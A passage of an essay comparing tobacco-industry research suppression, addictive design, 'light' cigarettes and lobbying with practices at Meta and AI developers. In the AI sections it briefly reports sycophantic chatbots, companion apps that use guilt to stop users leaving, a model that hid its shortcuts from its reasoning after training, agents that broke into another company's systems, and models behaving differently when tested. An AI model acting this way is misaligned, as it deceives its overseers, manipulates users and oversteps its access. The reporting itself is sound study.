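Philip Morris hired DeNoble in April 1980 to help find a nicotine substitute that would affect the brain in the same way without straining the heart. He took the job because he thought the research might make cigarettes safer. For the first two years he could not discuss its details with colleagues outside the project, and staff brought rats into the building at night or early in the morning.

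To test a substitute, DeNoble first needed a reliable measure of what nicotine did. His group fitted each rat with a tube into a vein and put it in a chamber with two levers, only one of which delivered a dose of nicotine. If a rat presses that lever more and more often and keeps doing so, psychologists call the drug a reinforcer, meaning that the animal will work to get it. At least three earlier papers had reported such experiments with nicotine, but the researchers had used food to get the rats started, which made the results hard to interpret. DeNoble's group got the rats started without food by delivering the dose in three or four seconds instead of eleven to thirteen.

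The rats pressed for nicotine until it ran out. When the researchers made each dose smaller, the rats pressed more often. The researchers then gave some rats mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and those rats did not press for nicotine. Rats given hexamethonium, which blocks nicotine's effects only outside the brain, kept pressing. The rats were therefore pressing for nicotine's effect on their brains. The study used about 18 animals.

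The rats' willingness to self-administer nicotine was one standard sign that people might abuse it, but it did not prove that nicotine was addictive, and DeNoble told his managers so at the time. Rats worked less hard for nicotine than for cocaine or amphetamine, and he called it a "weak reinforcer", although alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats. The group found a second sign in an experiment that Mele designed, in which rats developed tolerance, needing higher doses to show the same effect. But when the researchers suddenly took nicotine away from rats that had been receiving it regularly, the animals' behaviour did not change, which was evidence against addiction.

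Managers encouraged DeNoble to publish only one study, which found no withdrawal effects. In a 1983 memo recommending him for promotion, his supervisor, Jim Charles, called this result the "most important" of his findings for the company and the industry. Managers refused permission to publish the tolerance study. They also kept secret his research on acetaldehyde, a chemical in smoke that strengthened nicotine's effect, and at first had his group refer to it only by a code name.

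In late 1982, DeNoble presented the lever-pressing research at the company's New York headquarters, where Ross Millhiser, a senior executive, asked only why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". The company approved the paper in January 1983, the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it after peer review, and it was due to appear that September. Lawyers arrived in early 1983 and spent about six months copying the laboratory's documents. In July, Charles and Osdene told DeNoble to withdraw the paper. He recalled hearing that the work was sensitive and that New York management thought the timing was wrong.

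In November 1983 Shep Pollack, whom DeNoble remembered as the president of Philip Morris USA, watched the rats and asked whether this meant nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. On 5 April 1984 Charles praised DeNoble's work, then told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. DeNoble was told that the research was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. A week later the cages, equipment and data were gone.

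DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date. He asked for permission to publish in 1985, and Osdene refused. In 1986 he and Mele sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology* anyway and presented some of their work at conferences. The company's assistant general counsel sent DeNoble two letters, and the second threatened action over any further breach. By then one paper, on where in the brain nicotine acts, had gone to press, but they withdrew the lever-pressing paper for the second time.

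When Congressman Henry Waxman released the paper in 1994, Philip Morris said that DeNoble's research in general had not been censored and that some of it had been published, according to the Deseret News article *Firm Forced Withdrawal of '83 Study on Nicotine*. The second claim was true, but the journal's former editor said it was highly unusual for authors to withdraw a paper after it had been accepted.

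Some of DeNoble's testimony rests on his memory of conversations twenty years earlier, but the laboratory's 1983 annual report, the promotion memo and the lawyer's letters support the main points. The judgment also found that the companies had "concealed and suppressed research data" on nicotine addiction, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. DeNoble ended his testimony by denying that Philip Morris had been committed to a safer product. But Judge Kessler found that the government had failed to prove that companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports.

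Secrecy harmed science mainly by delaying it. Outside researchers published a convincing demonstration that rats would work to get nicotine in 1989, about six years after DeNoble's paper should have appeared.

### Meta's research on its users

The evidence about Meta consists of leaked documents, testimony and allegations in lawsuits. The leak came first, in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (renamed Meta that October), gave thousands of pages of internal documents to Congress, financial regulators and the *Wall Street Journal*. On one slide, company researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. A later slide gave the more careful finding that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies.

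Facebook did not deny that the slides were real. It replied that some of the research involved as few as 40 teenagers, and that on 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, girls who were struggling said more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt. This is a fair objection to the headlines, and asking people whether an app makes them feel worse is much weaker evidence than an experiment. But in August 2021, the month before the *Journal*'s articles, two senators had asked Facebook for its research on young users, and it had replied without handing over the studies.

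In 2020 Meta also ran an experiment, Project Mercury, in which its researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others, according to a court filing by school districts suing the company, which Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) summarises. The districts allege that Meta then called off further work and later told Congress it had no way to quantify harm to teenage girls. They quote one employee who insisted that the effect on social comparison was causal, and another who worried that silence would resemble tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves".

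These are allegations in a filing that quotes internal documents, which were still sealed when the filing became public in November 2025. Meta accused the districts of cherry-picking and said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. According to Legal Reader, Meta spokesman Andy Stone explained that people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and if they expect to feel better, they may say they do. Stone said Mercury was a pilot to see whether researchers could avoid this problem, and that it ended because they couldn't.

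Expectation effects are a weakness in such studies because participants know they have stopped using Facebook, but a company can describe that weakness in a paper. Outside economists had already published a larger deactivation experiment in 2020, which found a small improvement in well-being, and they discussed its limitations, so Meta was not hiding the only evidence of its kind. The allegation about Congress is more serious, if true, because it concerns what the company said it knew.

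The claims about virtual reality are closer to the tobacco lawyers' methods. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that after Haugen's leak the company's lawyers began screening, editing and sometimes vetoing research on sensitive subjects, including children's safety in virtual reality. Documents that whistleblowers gave to Congress reportedly included advice that researchers could involve lawyers so that their work would be protected by privilege. Sattizahn also described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother through a headset. According to Sattizahn, a manager ordered the researchers to delete the recording.

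Meta said the account used a few examples to create a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since the start of 2022, and that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Even if both statements are true, they don't establish how much the lawyers changed.

In October 2025 a District of Columbia judge ruled that privilege did not protect certain messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to limit or block findings about harm to teenagers. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling was a preliminary one about evidence, and it went much less far than Kessler's findings against the tobacco companies, which followed a full trial.

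Juries ruled against Meta in 2026, but on other questions. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a New Mexico jury found 26 of 29 public statements by the company and its executives about privacy and content rules wilfully deceptive. In California, a jury held Meta and Google liable for harm to a young user and awarded $6 million. *Meta, Google and others lawsuits (re minors' social media addiction, USA)* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) records that in June a judge refused a new trial, and that both companies said they would appeal.

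### What AI developers publish and withhold

The known disputes at AI developers mostly concern pressure on researchers, and none has revealed a hidden result comparable to the Cologne rat findings. In December 2020 Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, such as the analysis of faces or emotions. A manager reviewing a paper on recommendation systems told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though he added that they should not hide from the real challenges.

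The same month, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru said Google fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and Jeff Dean, its head of AI, said the paper ignored relevant research and had reached reviewers a day before the deadline. The paper drew mainly on published work, so Google suppressed no data, and the paper came out in March 2021. But Google's other researchers could see what had happened to a colleague who wrote critically about a product the company wanted to build.

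OpenAI's exit agreements affected more people. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. They also could not mention the agreement. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the terms, and the company released former employees from them. Like DeNoble's agreement, the promise had no end date, but his covered specific research, and no one has shown that OpenAI used its terms to conceal a particular finding.

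The closest AI parallel to a withheld study involves research on AI's economic harms. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left amid concern that the company had become reluctant to publish such work. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but should also build solutions. OpenAI said it had broadened its economic research. *Wired* relied on an internal message and unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot tell without seeing the unpublished work whether it was suppressed or just unfinished.

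AI developers also publish a good deal of information that makes them look bad, which cigarette companies rarely did. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their distress, and OpenAI released it alongside improvements to the product, but a company intent on secrecy would not have released it.

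In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google disclosed that it had accidentally penalised a model during one training run for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Developers sometimes let outsiders investigate too. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR published a report on the behaviour and reasoning of OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems.

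Disclosures like these deserve credit, but some put little business at risk. Google's disclosure of its training error is useful to other researchers and unlikely to drive away many customers. A company would have much more to lose by publishing a finding that a popular product makes some users ill or will eliminate their jobs. OpenAI's suicide estimate comes closer to that kind of finding than most of what developers release.

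### Signs of selective publication

A company that publishes selectively can look open to outsiders. A reader of the scientific journals in 1986 would have seen papers by Philip Morris's nicotine researchers but could not have known which ones were missing. The clues would have been indirect, such as an accepted paper that never appeared or a productive group that suddenly stopped work.

Published studies can mislead too. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* (Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues, 2011) compared Philip Morris's internal documents with papers the company had published on the safety of cigarette additives. After early results suggested that additives made smoke more toxic, the company changed its analysis and reported toxins relative to the amount of particles in the smoke. Suppose additives raise a toxin from 10 to 12 micrograms per cigarette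 and the particles from 10 to 12 milligrams. The smoker inhales 20% more of the toxin, but the reported ratio is still 1 microgram per milligram. Wertz and colleagues also warned that the studies used too few rats to rule out real effects.

Punishing companies for what their research finds could discourage them from doing it. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta analyst told jurors in Tennessee that the company should not release its user research, because a famous leak had shown that people would misinterpret and misrepresent it. Meta has an interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable. The tobacco companies' agreement to avoid biological research suggests that fear of lawsuits can stop companies from doing research.

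Suppose a company thinks a study has a 30% chance of finding serious harm, and that such a finding would add $100 million to its legal costs. The study's expected legal cost is then $30 million. If the company expects only $10 million of benefit from the resulting improvements, it is better off financially without the study. A $25 million fine for failing to test would reverse the decision, because skipping the study would then cost the company $35 million, counting the fine and the lost benefits. The company might still run a study too small to detect the harm, so regulators would also have to set standards for the research.

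Outsiders would also need to know which studies exist. American drug companies have to list most clinical trials on a public register, so outsiders can notice when one ends without published results. A similar register for experiments on users would have shown in 2020 that Meta had begun studying people who stopped using Facebook, and anyone could then have asked what the study found.

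## Designing for dependence and selling reassurance

Cigarette companies studied nicotine both to prepare for lawsuits and to learn how much of it a cigarette had to deliver to keep people smoking, and they designed their products accordingly. When smokers began to worry about cancer, the companies sold them filtered and "light" cigarettes that seemed safer than they were. Critics accuse technology companies of similarly building products that are hard to stop using and reassuring the public with measurements that miss the harm.

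### Nicotine as the product

In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1972 William Dunn, a psychologist at Philip Morris, advised his colleagues to think of the cigarette as "a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine" and of the pack as a container for a day's supply. Dunn was summarising research on why people smoke, not giving instructions for making cigarettes, but the companies did control the nicotine dose.

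The simplest way to control nicotine was blending. Some types of tobacco contain more nicotine than others, and leaves from higher on the plant contain more than lower ones, so a manufacturer could adjust the nicotine level by changing the mix. Brown & Williamson went further and used Y-1, a plant specially bred to contain about twice the usual nicotine. The company said that Y-1 was a blending tool and did not raise the nicotine in its finished cigarettes. Even if that was true, the company was still choosing how much nicotine its cigarettes contained.

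Ammonia may have made nicotine act faster. Most of the nicotine in smoke is bound to acids. The unbound form, called free-base nicotine, evaporates more easily and crosses cell membranes faster. Ammonia makes smoke less acidic, which increases the share of nicotine in this form. In water, the free-base share is roughly 1 / (1 + 10^(8 − pH)), which gives 1% at pH 6 and 3% at pH 6.5, so a small change in acidity can triple the free-base nicotine without adding any nicotine. Smoke is not a simple solution in water, so the formula is only a rough guide.

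According to *From Tobacco Cigarettes to Electronic Cigarettes*, Philip Morris discovered ammonia's effect in the early 1960s while evaluating ammonia-treated tobacco sheet in Marlboro, and rivals copied the treatment after Marlboro's success. But *Method for the Determination of Ammonia in Mainstream Cigarette Smoke* notes that companies also used ammonia for flavour and to make stronger sheet, and that scientists still debate the reasons for its use. Marlboro's advertising was also very successful, so its sales are poor evidence of ammonia's effect. A later study found no difference in blood nicotine between people smoking cigarettes with different ammonia levels, although *Spectrophotometric determination of ammonia levels in tobacco fillers* notes that none of those cigarettes had very little ammonia.

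Wertz and colleagues found that Philip Morris scientists had measured ammonia in the smoke of test cigarettes for the company's additives project, and that two of the three groups of additives had raised it. The company left the ammonia results out of its published report.

### Arguing over the word "addiction"

On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee. Congressman Ron Wyden asked each of them whether nicotine was addictive, and each said he believed it was not. James Johnston of R. J. Reynolds said cigarettes did not meet the classic definition of addiction because they do not intoxicate. The Justice Department investigated but did not charge the executives with perjury, which is hard to prove when the testimony is about what a witness believes.

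Johnston's definition had a long history. The 1964 Surgeon General's committee had called smoking a habit after a pharmacologist among its members persuaded it to use the World Health Organization's 1957 definitions. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) reports that the pharmacologist had undisclosed ties to the tobacco industry. The Surgeon General declared nicotine addictive in 1988, but the companies kept to the older criteria. They had a legal reason. A Tobacco Institute memo warned that companies "can't defend smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'".

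Philip Morris publicly acknowledged in 2000 that nicotine is addictive, under pressure from lawsuits and bad publicity. Elias and colleagues found that its scientists still thought nicotine was only one of several causes of smoking, along with stress, friends and surroundings. Many independent researchers agree with that view, but for years the company's executives used a version of it to mislead the public about whether smoking is addictive.

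Arguments about technology also tend to confuse heavy use, dependence and addiction. Heavy use means only that someone uses a product a lot. Dependence means that they need it and feel worse without it. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) uses the psychiatrist Aviel Goodman's definition of addiction, which requires repeated failure to control a behaviour and continuing it despite serious harm. A programmer who works with a chatbot all day is a heavy user but may be neither dependent nor addicted. A coffee drinker who gets headaches without coffee is dependent but hardly addicted. Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists AI addiction as a disorder.

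### Replacement smokers

Cigarette companies lose customers whenever smokers quit or die. In 1984 Diane Burrows, a researcher at R. J. Reynolds, wrote that younger adults were "the only source of replacement smokers". Stops With Me's *Big Tobacco's Playbook of Deception*, a campaign page, applies the phrase to children, but Burrows was writing about people aged 18 to 24. That distinction is a weak defence, because her own figures showed that only 31% of smokers had started after the age of 18. A company that wanted new smokers to choose its brand therefore had to appeal to them before then.

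In 1973 Claude Teague, whose 1953 survey had warned Reynolds about cancer, wrote a memo on new brands for the "youth market". In 1981 Myron Johnston, a Philip Morris researcher, wrote that "today's teenager is tomorrow's potential regular customer".

Reynolds began using the cartoon Joe Camel in American advertisements in the late 1980s. In 1991 Paul Fischer and colleagues asked 229 children aged three to six to match logos with products. About 91% of the six-year-olds matched Joe Camel with a cigarette, roughly as many as matched the Disney Channel logo with Mickey Mouse. Children who recognise a cartoon may never smoke, so figures on what teenagers smoked are better evidence. Government surveys found that Camel's share among adolescent smokers rose from 8.1% in 1989 to 13.3% in 1993, when its share of the whole market was about 4%. Camel was unusually popular with teenagers, though the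 surveys cannot show how many of them would have smoked another brand, or not smoked at all, without the campaign. Reynolds said the campaign was for adults and dropped it in 1997. Judge Kessler later found that the companies had marketed to young people and lied about it.

### Filters and "light" cigarettes

Few American cigarettes had filters in 1950, but about half did by 1960. Companies advertised filters as making cigarettes safer, though they largely did not. From 1952, Lorillard marketed Kent cigarettes with the claim that their "Micronite" filter protected smokers' health, but for several years the filter contained asbestos.

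Later, "light" cigarettes depended on machine measurements of tar and nicotine. From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission took these measurements with a device that drew a 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Manufacturers could lower the reading by making tiny holes in the filter, which let in fresh air and diluted the smoke. But smokers often cover some of these holes with their fingers or lips. They also puff harder or more often on low-yield cigarettes to get their usual dose of nicotine, a behaviour called smoker compensation.

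Suppose undiluted smoke contains 4 micrograms of nicotine per millilitre. A regular cigarette has no ventilation holes, while a light one has enough to make each puff half air. The person smoking the light cigarette covers half of the holes, which cuts the air to a quarter of each puff, and takes more and bigger puffs than the testing machine.

| | Puffs | Puff size | Share of air | Smoke drawn | Nicotine |
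|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, on the machine | 10 | 35 ml | none | 350 ml | 1.4 mg |
| Light, on the machine | 10 | 35 ml | 50% | 175 ml | 0.7 mg |
| Regular, smoked by a person | 10 | 45 ml | none | 450 ml | 1.8 mg |
| Light, smoked by a person | 12 | 50 ml | 25% | 450 ml | 1.8 mg |

The machine measures half as much nicotine from the light cigarette, but the two smokers take in the same dose, along with the tar. Real smokers vary, and some compensate only partly. The commission acknowledged from the start that its test could not reproduce how people smoke.

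In 1975, an internal Philip Morris study compared how people smoked Marlboro and Marlboro Lights. It found that smokers of the regular brand took in no less smoke when they switched to Lights. The company continued to sell Lights to people worried about their health.

In a 2004 study of more than 900,000 Americans, Jeffrey Harris, Michael Thun and colleagues found that smokers of low-tar and very-low-tar cigarettes had about the same risk of dying from lung cancer as smokers of medium-tar filter cigarettes. Smokers of high-tar cigarettes without filters had a higher risk, so the first filters may have done some good, but the later "light" brands apparently brought no further benefit. In 2014 the Surgeon General concluded that changes in cigarette design since the 1950s had increased the risk of one type of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma, and that ventilated filters might be partly responsible.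 Light cigarettes probably also did harm by giving worried smokers an alternative to quitting. In 2006 Judge Kessler barred the companies from using words such as "light" and "low tar".

### Engagement as a target

Social media companies funded by advertising earn more when people spend more time on their products. They measure engagement, which includes how long people stay and how often they return, comment or share. In 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said its early developers had asked how to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible. Endless feeds, autoplaying videos and frequent notifications all serve that purpose.

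A technology company can build a habit-forming product without a theory of addiction. It can show two versions to different users, keep the one they use more, and repeat this thousands of times. The resulting product may exploit a weakness in users that nobody at the company has identified. This makes intent harder to establish than it was for nicotine, but the company still chose usage as the measure of success.

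People regret some of the extra use. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated from an experiment that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. People apparently want the rest. Companies do not always maximise the time people spend on their services. Facebook said in early 2018 that changes to its service had cut use by about 50 million hours a day. Juries have since found against Meta over addictive design, while Techdirt's *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* (2026) calls the wider alarm a panic.

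### Chatbots that flatter

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days after users complained that the model had become absurdly flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check.

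OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's tendency to flatter users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it after trials with a small number of users went well. The model had been rewarded for what users liked in the moment, which included flattery. There is no sign that OpenAI intended this result.

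In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, typically because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who discussed personal problems with a flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

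Some companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, seem to pursue engagement more deliberately. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit in which five of six such apps used manipulative messages, including appeals to guilt, when users tried to say goodbye. These messages kept people talking longer.

### Do people become dependent on chatbots?

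In one of the first long trials of chatbot use, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

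By the end of the trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The link was stronger for dependence (a regression coefficient of 0.10) than for loneliness (0.03). But the researchers didn't assign people to spend more time with the chatbot, so those who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to it more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot was the reason.

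The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, and they suggest that a more engaging design does not always create more dependence. People assigned the expressive voice used the chatbot longest, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, yet at typical levels of use they were less dependent than those who typed. Most participants did little more than the required five minutes, so the trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to chatbots for hours.

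*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing dependence itself. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder by degrees, then had 2,028 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Psychologists associate wanting something more while liking it less with addiction. The warm versions did not improve or worsen people's mental health or social lives.

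Kirk and colleagues found the pattern in 23% of participants. They sorted people into four groups by whether liking and wanting rose or fell, so random drift in the ratings alone would put about a quarter of people in each. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Attachment also peaked with moderately warm versions and was lower with the warmest, whereas a larger dose of an addictive drug typically produces more dependence.

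Researchers can also study dependence by taking the product away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by about 0.10 standard deviations, and reported seeing more people in person. Their mood and general well-being did not change. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had started asking friends and colleagues for help instead. This suggests that a chatbot can affect someone's social life without acting as a companion.

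However, the participants knew whether they had stopped, so they may have reported what they expected to feel. Meta made the same objection to its own Facebook experiment. More of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%). The researchers adjusted for this, but the uneven dropout adds uncertainty to a small effect that was only just statistically significant.

Other studies have found mixed results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely just after talking to a companion chatbot than just before, though the benefit shrank over the week. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower well-being among Character.AI users over about a year, but only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a three-week trial with 183 people in which word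 games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup said it could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI or using AI made them lonelier. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) notes that well-being in the survey was more strongly linked to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits.

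Together, the trials suggest that chatbots make some people somewhat more attached to them and perhaps slightly lonelier. They don't show that chatbots are addictive in Goodman's sense, because none followed people who had repeatedly tried to stop and failed. Such people may exist, but a trial that follows ordinary users for a few weeks would include few of them.

### Safety scores as reassurance

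AI developers publish test results with their models, such as how often a model refuses to help with a weapon. These scores can be accurate and still be a poor guide to harm in everyday use, much as the smoking machine gave accurate readings for a way of smoking that no smoker used. Most tests cover a single answer or a short exchange, while dependence develops over weeks. *Brainrot* reports that developers' safety documents from 2022 to 2025 rarely covered addiction or loss of skills. Among some 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten on any threat to users' thinking or mental health. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they probably missed a few.

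*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks closely track a model's general ability, so a developer can report progress on safety when it has mostly built a more capable model. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. Ventilated cigarettes similarly performed differently in tests, delivering less tar and nicotine to smoking machines than to people.

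The tobacco case was worse in two respects. Philip Morris had a study showing that smokers got no less smoke from Lights and sold them anyway, and nobody has produced an equivalent document from an AI developer. Smokers also chose light brands because of the low readings, whereas few people choose a chatbot by its safety score, which is more likely to reassure regulators and business customers. Developers could make these scores more informative by adding measurements from real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. In October 2025, alongside its figures on suicidal conversations, it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

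### How chatbots differ from cigarettes

Unlike cigarettes, chatbots do not deliver a drug. About two-thirds of American smokers say they want to quit, but fewer than one in ten succeed in a given year. In the 2026 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 81% of those who finished the two-week course stayed off AI throughout, in return for $80. The study admitted only people who were willing to stop for that amount, which makes chatbots look easier to give up than they are, but a similar result with heavy smokers still seems unlikely.

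Chatbots are also useful for many things besides company. In a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations that Zhao and colleagues cite, about 77% of use was for practical guidance, information and writing, and 1.9% was for relationships and personal reflection. A developer could make its chatbot less flattering and lose little of this value, while a cigarette company that removed the nicotine would lose most of its customers. This argument is weaker for companion apps such as Character.AI, which families have sued over the deaths of young users, because the relationship is most of what these apps sell.

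A chatbot subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same amount whether they use it for one hour or a hundred, and the hundred hours cost the company more to provide. The company therefore benefits less directly from time spent than it would from advertising, although a customer who feels attached to a chatbot is less likely to cancel. But most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and in early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements on some of them, which gives it more reason to keep them talking.

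## Lobbying, front groups and pre-emption

Cigarette companies worked for decades to stop governments from regulating nicotine levels, advertising and the places where people smoke. Much of this was open lobbying of the kind any industry does. But some campaigns would have failed if the public had known who was paying for them.

### The Tobacco Institute

The American companies founded the Tobacco Institute in 1958 and paid for it in proportion to their sales. The institute lobbied, advertised and monitored public opinion. By 1978 it had 70 lobbyists. The next year Senator Edward Kennedy said that, dollar for dollar, they were probably the most effective lobby in Congress.

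The Tobacco Institute published a rebuttal of the Surgeon General's 1979 report one day before the report came out. A survey it commissioned from the Roper polling firm in 1978 found that nearly six in ten Americans thought smoking endangered non-smokers. Roper called this belief "the most dangerous development to the viability of the tobacco industry" so far. That warning helps explain why the companies later put so much money into research on indoor air.

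In January 1968, *True* magazine ran an article by Stanley Frank that treated the danger of smoking as an open question. Unlike the Tobacco Institute's pamphlets, the article did not disclose its industry backing. Brown & Williamson had paid Frank $500 to write it, and the institute paid Rosser Reeves, an advertising executive, $500,000 to publicise it and distribute a million copies. *Consumer Reports* exposed the arrangement that summer.

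### The 1965 labelling law

A week after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, the Federal Trade Commission proposed warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. One version said smoking was dangerous and might cause death from cancer and other diseases. The companies took the matter to Congress, where members from tobacco-growing states held powerful positions.

The law Congress passed in 1965 required only the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and only on packs. Until mid-1969, it barred the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements. It also barred states and cities from requiring any other health warning on packs. This last provision is an example of pre-emption, in which a higher level of government stops lower levels from making their own, often stricter, rules.

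The law did put a health warning on every pack in the country, which the companies had long resisted. But the warning also helped them in court, because they could argue that smokers had known the risk. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that a 1969 version of the law blocked some claims that companies had failed to warn their customers.

### Overriding local smoking bans

During the 1980s and 1990s, hundreds of American towns and cities restricted smoking in workplaces and restaurants. Tobacco companies found these local measures hard to fight, because councillors listened to their neighbours and there were too many councils to lobby. If 300 towns considered a ban and a company defeated 90% of the proposals, it would still face 30 bans, whereas a single state law could cancel all 30 and prevent any more.

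In 1994 Tina Walls, a Philip Morris executive, told colleagues that pre-emptive state laws would "shift the battle away from the community level" to state legislatures, where the company was stronger. Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist who had developed throat cancer, said much the same in public a year later. The companies often offered legislators a weak statewide restriction in exchange for pre-emption, so a politician could vote for a smoking law that also blocked stricter local ones. By the end of 1998, 30 states had pre-empted at least some local tobacco rules.

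### Front groups

A front group presents itself as independent while serving a sponsor that it hides or plays down. In 1993 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller set up the National Smokers Alliance with money from Philip Morris. Many of its members were real smokers who resented smoking bans, but a legislator who heard from them might not have known that a cigarette company had paid to organise them.

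The British smokers' group Forest, founded in 1979, also relies on tobacco money but now says so on its website. Its arguments about personal freedom are much like the Alliance's, and the disclosure lets people take the funding into account when judging them.

In 1994, Philip Morris and other tobacco companies spent about $18 million promoting Proposition 188, a Californian ballot measure, through a committee called Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions. Despite the committee's name, the measure would have replaced stricter local rules and the state's new workplace law with a weaker standard. Health groups and newspapers publicised who was behind it, and about 71% of voters rejected it.

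### Operation Berkshire and the WHO inquiry

The companies also coordinated their political strategy internationally. In 1976 Tony Garrett, chairman of Britain's Imperial Tobacco, proposed a joint defence code-named Operation Berkshire. The heads of seven of the world's largest cigarette companies met secretly at an English country house in June 1977. They wanted to stop governments from defeating the industry one company or country at a time, "with a resultant domino effect".

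Competing tobacco companies agreed not to concede voluntarily that smoking harms health, and to sue if governments tried to force certain concessions on them. They also founded a joint body, later called INFOTAB, which coordinated national trade associations, gathered intelligence on health campaigners and recruited allies. A health minister might therefore have mistaken a position agreed by foreign competitors for the local industry's own view.

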